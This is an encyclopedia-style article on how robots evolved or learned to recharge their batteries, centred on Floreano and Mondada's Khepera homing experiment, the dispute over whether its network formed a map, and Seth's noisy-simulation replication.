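# Evolved and learned battery recharging in autonomous robots

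## What must a robot do to keep its own battery charged?

Evolved and learned battery recharging is a branch of robotics in which robots acquire the ability to return to a power source instead of being programmed to do it. The work began in the 1990s, mostly with small wheeled robots in enclosed arenas. It draws on biology as much as engineering, because a foraging animal faces much the same problem as a robot looking for a charger. Some researchers bred control programs over many generations, a method called evolutionary robotics, and others let a single robot learn by trial and error. They wanted to know what the robot had acquired, such as a reflex or something like a map or hunger, and whether it would still work after someone moved the charger.

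A mobile robot carries a limited store of energy. If nobody is going to plug it in, it has to manage five things:

- **Sensing the charge.** The robot needs some signal that falls as the battery drains. Many experiments use a simulated battery: a counter in software that falls at each step and ends the robot's trial at zero, while real power comes from elsewhere.
- **Deciding when to stop working.** This depends on how far away the charger is, which the robot may not know.
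- **Finding the charger.** Laboratories usually put a lamp on it, so that the robot can steer towards the light. Biologists call such steering phototaxis.
- **Making contact.** Metal has to touch metal, a problem that today's household robots solve with purpose-built docks. With a simulated battery the problem disappears, since driving into a marked area can count as contact.
- **Leaving again.** A robot that never leaves the charger has a full battery and does no work.

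### Self-sufficiency, autonomy and the basic cycle

Much of the vocabulary comes from David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behaviour) who took up robots in the early 1990s. He distinguished self-sufficiency from autonomy. A self-sufficient robot obtains the energy it needs to keep operating without human help. Autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself, rather than an outside operator, decides what it does next. For example, a solar-powered rover whose operators choose every move needs nobody to recharge it, but it has almost no autonomy. A robot that picks its own route all day but relies on a technician to swap its batteries is autonomous in its movements but not self-sufficient. However, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition of autonomy in artificial-life research, and noted that engineers often use the word to mean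 a kind of self-sufficiency.

*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of the textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It says self-sufficiency is one thing that increases autonomy, because a self-sufficient robot does not depend on another agent for energy. By the chapter's definition, a robot powered through a cable is not self-sufficient. This definition excludes the robot in the best-known recharging experiment, a 1996 study in which a Khepera robot drew its power from a cable and the battery it had to recharge was simulated.

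The same chapter also defines an agent as self-sufficient if it can avoid irrecoverable deficits, which I think is the more useful definition for judging experiments. Its example is a robot that collects soda cans, which pile up while it charges. If the robot charges for too long, it can fail even with a full battery, because there are more cans than it could clear by working for all the time it has left.

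McFarland described a working robot's life as a basic cycle of working, searching for fuel, and refueling. McFarland and Spier (1997) studied this cycle in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*. According to Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, McFarland and Spier showed that a simple rule can keep a robot supplied with two different resources. The rule combines a deficit (how much of the resource the robot lacks) with a cue (how strongly the robot senses a supply of it). Wawerla and Vaughan object that such a rule reacts without looking ahead, so it ignores the penalty for switching activities.

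### Leaving too early and leaving too late

Suppose a robot's battery holds 100 units of energy. Driving uses 1 unit a minute, working uses 2, and the charger supplies 5. The work site is ten minutes from the charger, so a fully charged robot arrives with 90 units and needs 10 to get back.

| Charge when the robot stops working | Work per cycle | Length of the cycle | Share of time spent working |
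|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 20 minutes | 52 minutes | 38% |
| 10 units | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 50% |
| 8 units | 41 minutes | The robot stops two minutes short of the charger | None from then on |

A robot that leaves for the charger at 50 units is safe but spends too much of its time travelling. If it leaves at 8 units instead of 10, it works one minute longer but runs out of energy before it reaches the charger, and does no more work. In practice, the robot should leave with slightly more than 10 units, because journey times vary. In Wawerla and Vaughan's simulations, a trip of about 85 seconds varied by up to six seconds. Keeping two spare units would protect this robot against slower trips and reduce its work by only one minute per cycle.

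Wawerla and Vaughan derive the same rule in general form. The robot should stop working when its remaining charge equals the travel time multiplied by the rate at which travel uses energy. They allow an exception when working until the battery dies is worth more than recharging and working forever. Suppose the value of work is multiplied by β for each minute of delay. Let R be the value of the first work period, T the length of a full cycle in minutes, and B the value of the extra work the robot could do with the energy for the journey home. Cycling forever is then worth R/(1 − β^T), and working until the battery dies is worth R + B.

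In the example above, if work loses 1% of its value per minute, alternating between work and charging for ever is worth 1.81R and working until the battery runs flat is worth 1.10R, so the robot should go home to charge. If work loses 10% per minute, as it might in a rescue, alternating is worth 1.0002R and running flat 1.006R, so the robot should keep working. The robot's owner cares about the work and not about the robot's lifespan, which Wawerla and Vaughan call a key difference between robots and animals. Their model also gives a reason not to always charge the battery fully, since every minute on the charger delays the work.

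### Tortoises and Lego robots

Around 1950, W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built robots that could recharge themselves. Each of his "tortoises" had three wheels, a shell, one photocell, one touch contact and two vacuum tubes. In the dark, the photocell and the steering wheel turned together and the machine wandered. A moderate light stopped the turning, so the tortoise drove towards it. A very bright light started the turning again, and the tortoise veered off.

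Walter put a charger and a bright lamp inside a hutch. A robot tortoise with a fresh battery would approach the hutch and then swerve away from the glare. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the photocell lost sensitivity, so the tortoise responded to the lamp as it would to a moderate light and drove in. The charging current disconnected the motors. Once the battery was full, the motors came back on and the tortoise drove out, away from the lamp.

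The tortoise learned none of this, because Walter designed it all into the circuit. No component measured how much charge was left or estimated the distance to the hutch. The tortoise needed some luck, because it had to be near the hutch when its sensitivity dropped.

In the 1990s Luc Steels and McFarland devised a more demanding world for robots at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Andreas Birk later helped develop it. *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, a 1994 conference paper by Steels, describes Lego robots with rechargeable batteries and a charging station made of two disks on poles, marked by a blue light. The battery began to charge when rods on the robot's top and bottom touched the disks. Elsewhere in the arena, boxes with yellow lamps drew on the same energy supply. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995) calls the lamps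 parasites, because too little energy remained for recharging when all of them were fully lit. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, but the lamp slowly recovered. In Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem*, Birk describes this as a working task "which is paid in energy".

Steels's program had no step that chose between working and charging. Several simple behaviours ran at once, and the program added up their effects on the motors. To steer towards the station, it added this amount to the speed of the right wheel, and the opposite amount to the left:

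constant × (blue light on the left − blue light on the right) × energy debt

If the light is stronger on the left, the right wheel speeds up and the robot turns left, towards the station. The energy debt, which Steels compares to hunger, grows as the battery empties, so a depleted robot turns more sharply than a full one. The formula multiplies a cue by a deficit, and the rule that McFarland and Spier studied uses the same two quantities.

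Steels wrote no separate instructions for parking, dimming a lamp or leaving at a set charge. The robot parked by steering towards the blue light, hitting the side of the station, backing off and trying again until it slid between the disks. It dimmed lamps because it was attracted to yellow light and retreated after a bump. Incoming current held the robot still, and as the battery filled, the current fell until the default forward motion took over. The robot also left if the lamps were taking too much of the supply, which was when it needed to dim them.

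Steels calls such effects "emergent", but the robots did not learn them. He built in the hunger, the attraction to each colour and the retreat from obstacles, and experience changed none of them. He demonstrated a working system but gave no survival times or comparison with other controllers. Steels intended that one robot could not survive alone, yet he reports that the finished system worked as well with one robot as with two. Observers who did not know the design still saw cooperation. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, Birk introduced learning to the ecosystem in 1996, with robots that learned to choose between recharging and fighting off the lamps.

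### Controllers, evolution and learning

A controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A neural network, in this setting, is a handful of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe a very small one for the Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. Eight units receive the readings of eight infrared sensors, and two units drive the wheels. Each wheel unit multiplies every reading by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a range from 0 to 1. An output of 1 means full speed in one direction, 0 means full speed in the other, and 0.5 means stop. (The real network also had an adjustable threshold and some feedback between the wheel units.)

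Suppose a sensor on the left reads 0.8 because a wall is near, and its connections to the left and right wheels have weights of +2 and −2. The sums are 1.6 and −1.6, and the outputs are about 0.83 and 0.17. The left wheel runs forwards and the right wheel backwards, so the robot turns away from the wall. Different weights could send it into the wall, so the problem is to find good weights.

Floreano and Mondada used a genetic algorithm to find the weights of the network that controls the robot. They began with 80 strings of random values, each encoding the weights of one network. Every network drove the robot for about 24 seconds and received a score. The algorithm then copied the better strings more often, recombined pairs of them, made a few random changes and tested the new generation. One generation took about 40 minutes on the physical robot, so a hundred took nearly three days. Silva,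 Correia and Christensen (2016) explain in *Evolutionary Robotics* that most groups evolve controllers in simulation because of such delays. However, a controller that succeeds in simulation may fail on the real machine, a problem researchers call the reality gap.

The fitness function is the formula that produces the score. For a robot in a looping maze, Floreano and Mondada used

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

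where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between the two wheels and i the reading of the most active infrared sensor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot going straight at half speed, with a sensor reading of 0.2, scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A robot spinning on the spot at full speed scores zero.

The formula rewards speed, straight motion and distance from walls, but leaves other behaviour unspecified. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that the best robots drove with their six-sensor side in front rather than their two-sensor side, although the score did not favour either direction. They also settled at about half the possible speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots hit walls before detecting them. The 1996 Khepera experiment applied this approach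 to recharging, with a score that had no term for the charger.

Reinforcement learning trains a single robot during its lifetime. The designer chooses a reward, for example 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else. The robot estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and it corrects the estimate after every step. Suppose the estimate for "turn towards the lamp when the battery is low" is 2, and the reward received plus the reward now expected comes to 5. A robot that corrects a tenth of the error each time raises its estimate to 2.3. Over many trips, the estimates rise first for the last turn before contact and later for earlier choices, back to the decision to stop working. Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues used Q-learning, a common version of this method, to balance a social robot's energy management against its engagement with users.

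In the simplest evolutionary experiments, the controller's weights stay fixed throughout a robot's trial, and the only feedback may be a single score at the end. A controller that lets the battery run flat leaves few or no copies, and the search continues with the others. A learning robot gets feedback at every step and can adjust if the charger moves, but if it runs out of power before finding the charger, it stops learning until someone rescues it. Researchers can also combine the two methods by letting evolution set the starting weights, the speed of learning or even the reward, while the robot learns the rest during its life.

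## How did a Khepera robot evolve to use a charger that its score never mentioned?

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) describes a Khepera that drove back to a charging area just before its simulated battery ran out. Roboticists call this return to a particular place homing. A genetic algorithm produced the controller, using a fitness function whose only two terms rewarded fast wheels and distance from walls. Neither term depended on the charger, the lamp above it or the battery.

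The experiment tested the idea that a designer can get more complex behaviour by changing the robot and its surroundings, without describing that behaviour in the score. Floreano had seen something like this in simulation in 1993. His creatures earned points only for the food they ate, and they evolved to return to the nest where they could eat it.

### The corridor experiment

The homing experiment developed from an earlier maze experiment that Floreano and Mondada first described in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994). The maze was a single looping corridor, 8 to 12 cm wide, and measured about 80 by 50 cm on the outside. The robot was 55 mm across, so it nearly always had a wall within range of some sensor. The fitness function, V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i), rewarded speed, straight driving and distance from walls.

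Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures* that their first formula, V × (1 − i), had no term for straight driving, and that the robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the widest space available. This scored well because the wheels turned fast and the robot stayed clear of the walls. They did not want the robots to circle, so they added a penalty for turning and tried several versions of it before settling on the square root.

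Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, distinguish scores that measure the causes of a behaviour from scores that measure its effects, which helps to explain the circles. For a walking robot, a score could measure the rhythm of the signals that drive the legs or how far the robot walks. V measures a cause, since wheels can turn fast without taking the robot anywhere.

With the full formula, the best robots were driving smooth laps by about the fiftieth generation. In the earliest generations, the highest scorers crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second while most others spun on the spot. The later robots reached 48 mm per second, out of a possible 80. Floreano and Mondada then tested some of the best controllers under different lighting, among unfamiliar objects and on other Kheperas, whose sensors responded slightly differently. The robots still avoided every obstacle.

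They also compared the evolved robot with a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple hand-designed controller in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite wheel. If the vehicle drives straight into a corner, the signals from the two sides cancel and it gets stuck. The evolved robot never got stuck this way, because its wheel commands depended on its previous commands as well as its sensors.

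Floreano and Mondada were less satisfied with how much of this behaviour they had specified. They argue that a robot is hardly autonomous if the experimenter dictates its behaviour through a detailed score. So in the homing experiment they removed the straightness term and gave the robot a battery and a place to recharge it.

### The arena, the robot and the network

The new arena measured 40 by 45 cm and had plain walls and a grey paper floor. A 25 cm tower in one corner held 15 small lamps, the only light in the room. Under the tower, Floreano and Mondada painted a black sector on the floor with a radius of about 8 cm. This was the charging area, and it covered about 3% of the floor.

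The robot was again the Khepera, which weighed 70 grams. Its controller received 12 inputs:

- eight infrared readings, which rose when a wall came within 4 or 5 cm;
- two readings of ambient light, from opposite sides of the body;
- one reading from a sensor under the robot, which switched off over black floor;
- the charge left in the simulated battery.

These inputs fed five hidden units, which fed two motor units, one for each wheel. Each hidden unit also received the previous outputs of all five through recurrent connections, so the same sensor readings could lead to different movements depending on what the robot had just been doing.

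The network had 102 adjustable numbers, or genes: 60 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 25 among the hidden units, 10 from the hidden units to the motors, and a threshold for each of the seven hidden and motor units. All started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5.

Each generation contained 100 such strings of genes, which took turns controlling the same robot. Each controller's weights stayed fixed while it drove. Between controllers, the program ran the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the next one would not start exactly where the last had finished.

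Once all 100 had driven, the genetic algorithm bred the next generation as in the corridor experiment. Each gene had a one-in-five chance of changing, by up to 0.5 in either direction, so a new string differed from its parents in about 20 genes.

A small, sturdy robot suited this method because evolution starts with random controllers, many of which drive into walls. Mondada and Floreano say that a Khepera that hit a wall at its top speed of 8 cm per second suffered no damage. They warn that a robot 20 times larger, driving 20 times faster, would not survive the collision.

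A cable suspended above the arena powered the robot and connected it to a workstation that ran the neural network and the genetic algorithm. Floreano and Mondada did not think the cable limited the robot's autonomy, since the whole program could have run on board. They also describe the evolved behaviour as having characteristics of self-sufficiency, because the robot could keep itself "alive" by recharging. However, it recharged only a simulated battery, since the black corner was painted paper and supplied no electricity.

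### The simulated battery

Every robot started with a full battery, which drained at a constant rate and lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds each, or about 20 seconds. If the robot drove over the black area, the battery filled instantly, and if the charge reached zero, the trial ended. The program also ended any trial that reached 150 steps, about a minute, because a robot that stayed on the charger or kept returning to it could otherwise have gone on forever. As Floreano and Keller point out, a robot had to recharge at least twice to last all 150 steps.

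Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. The Khepera's own battery ran for about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge. They estimate that the same evolutionary run would have taken about six years with the real battery, instead of ten days.

A rough calculation supports them. The run had 240 generations of 100 controllers, or 24,000 trials. If every trial had used one battery charge and been followed by one recharge, the run would have taken 28,000 hours, or just over three years. Robots that recharged during their trials would have taken longer. Mondada and Floreano give a higher estimate of more than 270 times the run's actual length, or over seven years.

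A real charger, then under construction, was meant to grip the Khepera, disconnect the neural network while the battery charged, and then release the robot. The black paint stood in for this charger, and a single step anywhere on the black area immediately gave the robot a full charge.

The distances were also short. At top speed, the robot could travel about 1.5 metres on a full battery, or two and a half times the arena's diagonal. The charger was never more than about 20 steps away in a straight line. The robot still had to find it, judge when to go there, and leave afterwards.

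### How the score rewarded recharging

At each step, the robot earned

Φ = V × (1 − i)

where V is again the average wheel speed and i the strongest proximity reading. The robot's own wheels and sensors supplied both values, so nobody had to measure its performance from outside. The program added up the points, left out any steps on the black area, and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lasted.

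Suppose a robot's wheels turn at three quarters of full speed and its strongest proximity reading is 0.2. It earns 0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 points per step. If it never finds the charger, it stops at step 50 with 30 points and a fitness of 30/150 = 0.20. If it lasts 150 steps and spends six of them on the charger, it earns points on the other 144, for a total of 86.4 and a fitness of 86.4/150 = 0.576.

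The two robots drive equally well, but the second scores almost three times as much because it drives for longer. This advantage depends on the program dividing by 150. If it had divided by the number of steps each robot lasted, the first would have scored 0.60 and the second 0.576, so recharging would have been a slight disadvantage.

The table compares these two robots with some other strategies.

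| Strategy | Points per step off the charger | Steps lasted | Steps that earn points | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recharges | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Spins at full speed, far from any wall | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Recharges once, with three steps on the charger | 0.6 | 100 | 97 | 0.39 |
| Recharges twice, with six steps on the charger | 0.6 | 150 | 144 | 0.576 |
| Reaches the charger after 20 steps and stays there | 0.6 | 150 | 20 | 0.08 |

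Floreano and Mondada recognised that a robot could circle at full speed in the middle of the arena instead of homing. However, a robot that never recharges cannot score more than 0.33, even if it earns the maximum at every step. A robot that recharges twice can beat that with only 0.35 points per step.

Selection could therefore favour recharging before any controller was good at it. A robot wandering at random would sometimes cross the black corner and gain up to 50 more steps to earn points. Its genes would then tend to be copied more often, sometimes with changes that made the next crossing more likely.

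The robot also had to leave the charger to score well, because Floreano and Mondada awarded no points there. They later found that this rule made little difference, since the formula gave values close to zero in such a tight corner anyway. They suggest repeating the experiment without a fitness function, simply copying the robots that last longest. In this arena, I expect this would favour robots that park on the charger, because parking is the easiest way to reach 150 steps.

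### What the designers still supplied

This score specifies little about how to do the task compared with most scores in the field. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveyed research on real robots and found that much of it used hand-written scores that more or less defined how the robot should do its task. Even some work on simple homing used complex scores that pushed evolution towards a solution the designers already knew.

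However, a designer can give hints outside the score, and Floreano and Mondada gave several. They put the room's only light above the charger and gave the robot sensors to detect it. The floor sensor detected when the robot had reached the charger, and the battery sensor measured the remaining charge. Without the battery reading, the controller would have had to use its recurrent connections to track the time since its last recharge.

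They did not supply the links between these signals and the wheels. At the start, a low battery reading was as likely to turn the robot away from the light as towards it. Using only one score per trial, evolution had to find weights that made the robot respond to the light when its battery was low.

In a later overview, Floreano and Mondada attribute the difference between the corridor robots and the homing robots mainly to the environment, in which they include the robot's own body and sensors. The early corridor runs give this some support, since the same score, V × (1 − i), produced circling in the corridor and homing in the arena. But the homing robot also had hidden units and four more inputs, and its lifespan depended on what it did, whereas every corridor robot had exactly 80 steps. I suspect the variable lifespan mattered most, because without it the robot would have gained nothing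 by recharging.

### What evolved in ten days

Floreano and Mondada left the robot running in the dark room and went in from time to time to replace blown bulbs. The first generations took about 45 minutes each, and later ones took longer because the robots lasted longer. The average and best scores both rose over the 240 generations and were still rising at the end. Floreano and Mondada thought the highest achievable score in this arena was about 0.7.

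The best robots began to reach the 150-step limit after about 150 generations, according to Mondada and Floreano. Over the last 90 generations, the best robots also spent less time on the charger, as expected from the score.

Floreano and Mondada then studied the best controller of the final generation. They fitted the robot with a small "helmet" that computed its position from laser signals, and they recorded its movements together with its network's activity. When they started the robot on the charging area, it left quickly and drove in long, slightly curved lines at nearly full speed, mostly in reverse. It always turned right when it met a wall.

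The robot returned to the charger when its battery was down to about 10%, enough for five steps, or less than two seconds. It stayed only long enough to turn round and drive out. Later accounts give narrower margins. The overview by Floreano and Mondada gives two or three steps, and Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* gives about 2% of a full charge, or one step.

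Returning this late is risky, and in the worked example the robot gains little by it. A more cautious robot that recharges whenever its battery falls to half would make five visits in 150 steps instead of two. At three steps per visit, it would score 0.54 instead of 0.576. A robot that waits and then misses the charger on its first trip scores only 0.20. Waiting is therefore the better strategy only if the robot misses the charger this way in fewer than about one trial in ten.

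Once the evolved robot had found the charger for the first time, it always managed to return, a very large number of times and not always by the same route. But when Floreano and Mondada placed it at rest in various parts of the arena, it missed the charger from a few combinations of position and direction, mostly by a few millimetres and at most by 3 cm. It could reach the charger from the same places if it arrived there already moving, because its recurrent connections carried over some of its recent activity.

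Another test showed that the battery reading changed where the robot went. Floreano and Mondada started the robot from four places equally far from the charger, first with a full battery and then with 12% of a charge, enough for six steps at most. The robot avoided the charging area when the battery was full but drove straight there when it was low. They also examined the hidden units and switched off the lamp to find out how the robot was navigating.

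These tests all concern one controller from one run, but Floreano and Mondada repeated the evolution from different random weights and reached comparable performance in 150 generations instead of 240. They had only partial success when they added obstacles to the arena.

The method was also so slow that Mondada and Floreano concluded it was practically impossible to develop useful behaviour this way on a physical robot alone. They hoped that combining simulation with real robots would help.

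### The same score in simulation

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth repeated the experiment in simulation, with the same fitness function and kind of network. He ran one set of simulations with a lot of noise, meaning random variation in things like the sensor readings, the robot's movements and the size of the arena, and another set with very little. Both sets produced robots that recharged repeatedly and scored equally well, but evolution was slower with little noise.

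The controllers from the noisy simulations also worked on real Kheperas without adjustment, though they occasionally bumped into a wall. Those from the low-noise simulations did not work well on the real robot. The successful transfer is independent evidence that the score can produce homing, and the simulated runs took far less than ten days.

The low-noise robots used a simpler strategy of driving in straight lines and turning at walls, which in such a predictable arena happened to take them over the charger often enough. They made little use of the light or the battery reading. They scored just as well, because the score depended on how long a robot kept driving, not on how it found the charger. Floreano and Mondada's robot did more than follow a fixed route, since it avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight to it when the battery was low.

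## Did the evolved robot have a map, or only reflexes?

Floreano and Mondada concluded that their Khepera had developed an "internal neural topographic map" of the arena, which let it choose a route home to suit its position and remaining charge. This is a bigger claim than that the robot evolved to recharge, since nobody had designed a map into the network. The robot's movements alone cannot establish that it had a map, because a robot without one can return to a lamp by driving towards the light.

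In this dispute, a reflex is a fixed link from the current sensor readings to the wheels, such as turning when a wall is near. A robot with internal state can respond differently to the same readings, depending on what it was doing a moment ago. To have a map, the robot must also have activity inside its network that varies with its position, and must use that activity to choose where to go. Many people would further expect a map to supply information that the sensors do not currently provide, for example where the charger is when the lamp is off.

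The simplest alternative to the map explanation is that the robot steers by the light and changes how it steers as its charge falls. Steels's Lego robots did this without a map.

### Recording the network while the robot drove

To find out how the Khepera returned to its charger, Floreano and Mondada borrowed methods from animal research and compared the activity of its five hidden units with its position as it drove. The robot usually made three or four turns at the walls before heading for the charger. Its paths differed even when it started from the same place, because of sensor noise, friction and the activity already circulating in the network.

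Two of the hidden units were highly active nearly all the time, except when the robot approached a wall. Floreano and Mondada interpreted these two as controlling straight driving and obstacle avoidance. The fifth unit's activity stayed low and constant, apart from two steps after each turn, until the battery was running low. It then rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. They inferred that this unit checked the battery and planned the last part of the route.

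They also cut all the recurrent connections, and the robot could no longer navigate properly. This suggests that the controller needed some memory of its recent activity, but the test is crude. Removing 25 connections changes the total input to every hidden unit, which could disrupt even a network that didn't use memory. Holding the recurrent signals at their average values while the robot drove would have been a fairer test. Better evidence of memory is that the robot reached the charger from some places only if it was already moving when it came to them.

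### Switching off the lamp

Floreano and Mondada then switched off the lamp and started the robot near the centre of the arena. It still drove in long lines and turned at the walls, although the lines curved more than usual. When it had 18 steps of charge left, it began to circle in the middle of the arena and kept circling until its battery ran out.

They thought the robot was probably circling to find a light source. They also used the circling to estimate when the robot normally starts for home. Eighteen steps use about a third of a full battery, so the robot probably starts heading for the charger before its last turn at a wall, not in the final few steps.

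The robot's circling shows how heavily it depended on the lamp. But even a robot that had stored the charger's position and kept track of its own movements would have been lost, because the lamp was off from the start. The arena was nearly square with four plain walls, so from a distance only the lamp distinguished one corner from another, and without it the robot couldn't work out where it was. Floreano and Mondada could have learned more by switching off the lamp after the robot had started back toward the charger.

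The comparison of full and low batteries fits well with a robot that steers by light. As the charge fell, the Khepera switched from avoiding the lamp to approaching it, and a network can produce that reversal without storing where things are.

### The plots behind the map

The evidence for the map itself comes from a separate set of measurements. Floreano and Mondada held the recurrent signals at an average level, placed the robot at regularly spaced points across the arena, and took one reading of each hidden unit at each point. They did this with a full battery and with a low one, and with the robot facing either the lamp or the opposite corner. (The robot mostly drove in reverse, so "facing" here means the direction in which it would have driven.)

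Floreano and Mondada then drew each unit's activity as contours over a plan of the arena. The fifth unit had similar activity at neighbouring points. When the robot faced away from the lamp, the contours ran in a regular order towards the charger. When it faced the lamp, the pattern was quite different, but the charging area still stood out, with what they call "a sort of gate" in front of it. The gate's entrance was on the side from which the robot usually approached. Three of the other units had less precise patterns.

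Floreano and Mondada compared the fifth unit with two kinds of cell in rat brains. A place cell, found in the hippocampus, fires only when the rat is in a particular part of its environment. A head-direction cell, found in nearby regions, fires according to which way the rat's head points. The fifth unit's activity varied with both the robot's position and its heading.

They called the similarity "only functional". A rat's location corresponds to which of its place cells are firing, while the robot's corresponded to how active a single unit was. They still concluded that stimulus and reaction could not fully explain the robot's behaviour, because an internal representation of the environment came between them. They noted that psychologists had reached a similar conclusion nearly 50 years earlier, citing Edward Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps in rats.

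### Could the light have produced the pattern?

The way they took these readings weakens the conclusion. Because the recurrent signals were held constant, the fifth unit's activity depended only on the network's 12 inputs at that instant. The battery reading was the same at every point on a given plot, and so was the floor reading everywhere outside the black corner. The infrared sensors detected walls only within 4 or 5 cm. In the middle of the arena, only the readings from the two light sensors could vary, so the contours there can only reflect the light that reached the robot.

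A made-up unit shows how easily such a pattern arises. Suppose it receives only the two light readings, F from the sensor at the leading end of the robot and B from the one at the trailing end, with weights of +2 and −2:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^−(2F − 2B))

Suppose the sensor facing the lamp reads 0.9 near the charger, 0.5 in the middle of the arena and 0.1 in the far corner, while the other sensor reads zero.

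| Position of the robot | Activity when facing the lamp | Activity when facing away |
|---|---|---|
| Near the charger | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Middle of the arena | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Far corner | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A plot of this unit's activity would have orderly contours around the charger, and the pattern would reverse when the robot turned around. The unit would seem to respond to both place and heading, yet it consists of two weights and has no memory. The Khepera's real plots had more detail, some of which could have come from sensor readings of nearby walls.

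Floreano and Mondada mention earlier work that supports the same conclusion. Treves, Miglino and Parisi had evolved simulated agents that used landmarks to find a hidden location, and the agents' networks showed similar patterns of activity. These were simple feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from the sensors to the motors without looping back. Activity that varies with position can therefore arise in a network that only reacts to what it senses.

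It is also unclear whether the robot used the pattern to navigate. The fifth unit's plots were very similar at full and low charge, although the robot avoided the charger when full and drove to it when low. Floreano and Mondada argue that the unit had a dual role, responding to both position and battery charge. They say the single readings obscured its response to the battery, while the recordings of the moving robot obscured its response to position.

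They tried to observe both at once by disconnecting the wheels, leaving the recurrent connections working, and recording the units for a few seconds at each place. All the units fell into cycles of activity unrelated to the robot's position, heading or charge. The clearest evidence for the map therefore comes from a network with part of its activity artificially frozen. The cycles do not refute the map, because the network had never encountered disconnected wheels during its evolution.

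The word "representation" is easier to defend than "map". Selection had fitted the weights to this arena over 240 generations, and the gate in the fifth unit's activity matched the robot's usual approach. The unit's activity therefore varied across the arena in a way that could have helped the robot get home. However, the experiment gives no evidence that the robot had a map that still worked when the light went out.

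### Six noisy evolutions and six quiet ones

Seth's replication in simulation is a better test of what the score could produce, because he compared several evolved robots and changed their surroundings in various ways. He used a method from *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), which is about how to build simulations whose controllers will work on real robots.

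The designer first decides which features of the world the behaviour may depend on. Seth chose the infrared sensors' response to walls, the light sensors' response to a distant lamp, and how the wheels move the robot. The simulation models these features with random errors, so a controller has to tolerate small mistakes in the model. It makes everything else too unreliable for a successful controller to depend on.

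In Seth's high-noise simulations, the sensor readings, the robot's position and the sharpness of its turns all varied randomly within a trial. A robot that hit a wall bounced off to a random nearby position, with a large random change in heading and speed. Each candidate drove in twelve trials, which varied in the size of the arena, the radius of the charging area and the angle over which the light sensors could detect the lamp. In the low-noise simulations, nothing varied between trials and very little varied within them.

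Seth then ran simulated tests on six robots from each kind of simulation. The two groups' paths were not obviously different in the normal arena, but differences appeared when he removed things.

| Change to the arena | Robots evolved with little noise | Robots evolved with high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp removed | Kept driving in straight lines and turning at walls | Began in fairly straight lines, then circled |
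| Black charging area removed | Kept driving in straight lines and turning at walls | Went to where it had been and searched nearby |
| Walls removed (one robot of each kind) | Reached the charger just once in a series of trials | Reached the charger far more often, sometimes more than once in a trial |

For the test without walls, Seth extended the charging area into a full circle around the lamp. The low-noise robot could not turn without a wall to react to, so it drove away. The high-noise robot also did worse than usual, but it could turn back towards the light. This comparison involved only one robot of each kind, whereas all six robots in each group behaved consistently in the other two tests.

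The robot searched around the missing charger, as one would expect if it steered by the light when its charge was low. Driving to the lit corner no longer refilled the battery, so this rule would keep it near the light.

Seth also fed short bursts of activity into selected network inputs and recorded which hidden units responded. Significantly more hidden units responded strongly to the light and battery inputs in the high-noise robots than in the low-noise robots. The hidden units in the low-noise robots responded almost entirely to the infrared sensors and were nearly inactive when the walls were removed. Both groups had the same network layout and differed only in their weights.

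The simple strategy failed under high noise because random bounces and changing arena sizes kept the robot's path from leading back to the charger on time. A robot that looked for the lamp therefore had an advantage. Seth changed many kinds of noise at once, so his results cannot show which mattered most.

Seth informally explains why evolution was faster with high noise. In the quiet simulations, a population may settle on the simple wall-based strategy and then need several unhelpful changes before it reaches a better one. High noise makes the simple strategy useless, so the population does not get stuck there. Seth does not rule out that robots could evolve to use the light without noise, and he suggests that a more specific fitness function might have the same effect as noise.

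Seth tested the high-noise controllers on real Khepera robots in a makeshift arena with wooden walls and a torch at one corner. When he changed this arena as he had changed the simulated one, the physical robots circled and searched too. The low-noise controllers, which depended on one predictable feature of the arena, transferred badly, as earlier work on the reality gap had led him to expect.

The difference appeared only in the altered arenas. An experimenter who had tested the robots only in the normal arena might have thought the low-noise robots were looking for the charger.

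### What each side later said

Seth noted that Floreano and Mondada's robot behaved like his high-noise robots, but he drew a different conclusion about the network. He thought the high-noise robots used the light to find the charger and could act on an internal state that depended partly on the remaining charge. He did not plot his units' activity across the arena, so it may have had contours like those in the Khepera's network, but he could explain his robots' behavior without calling any of that activity a map.

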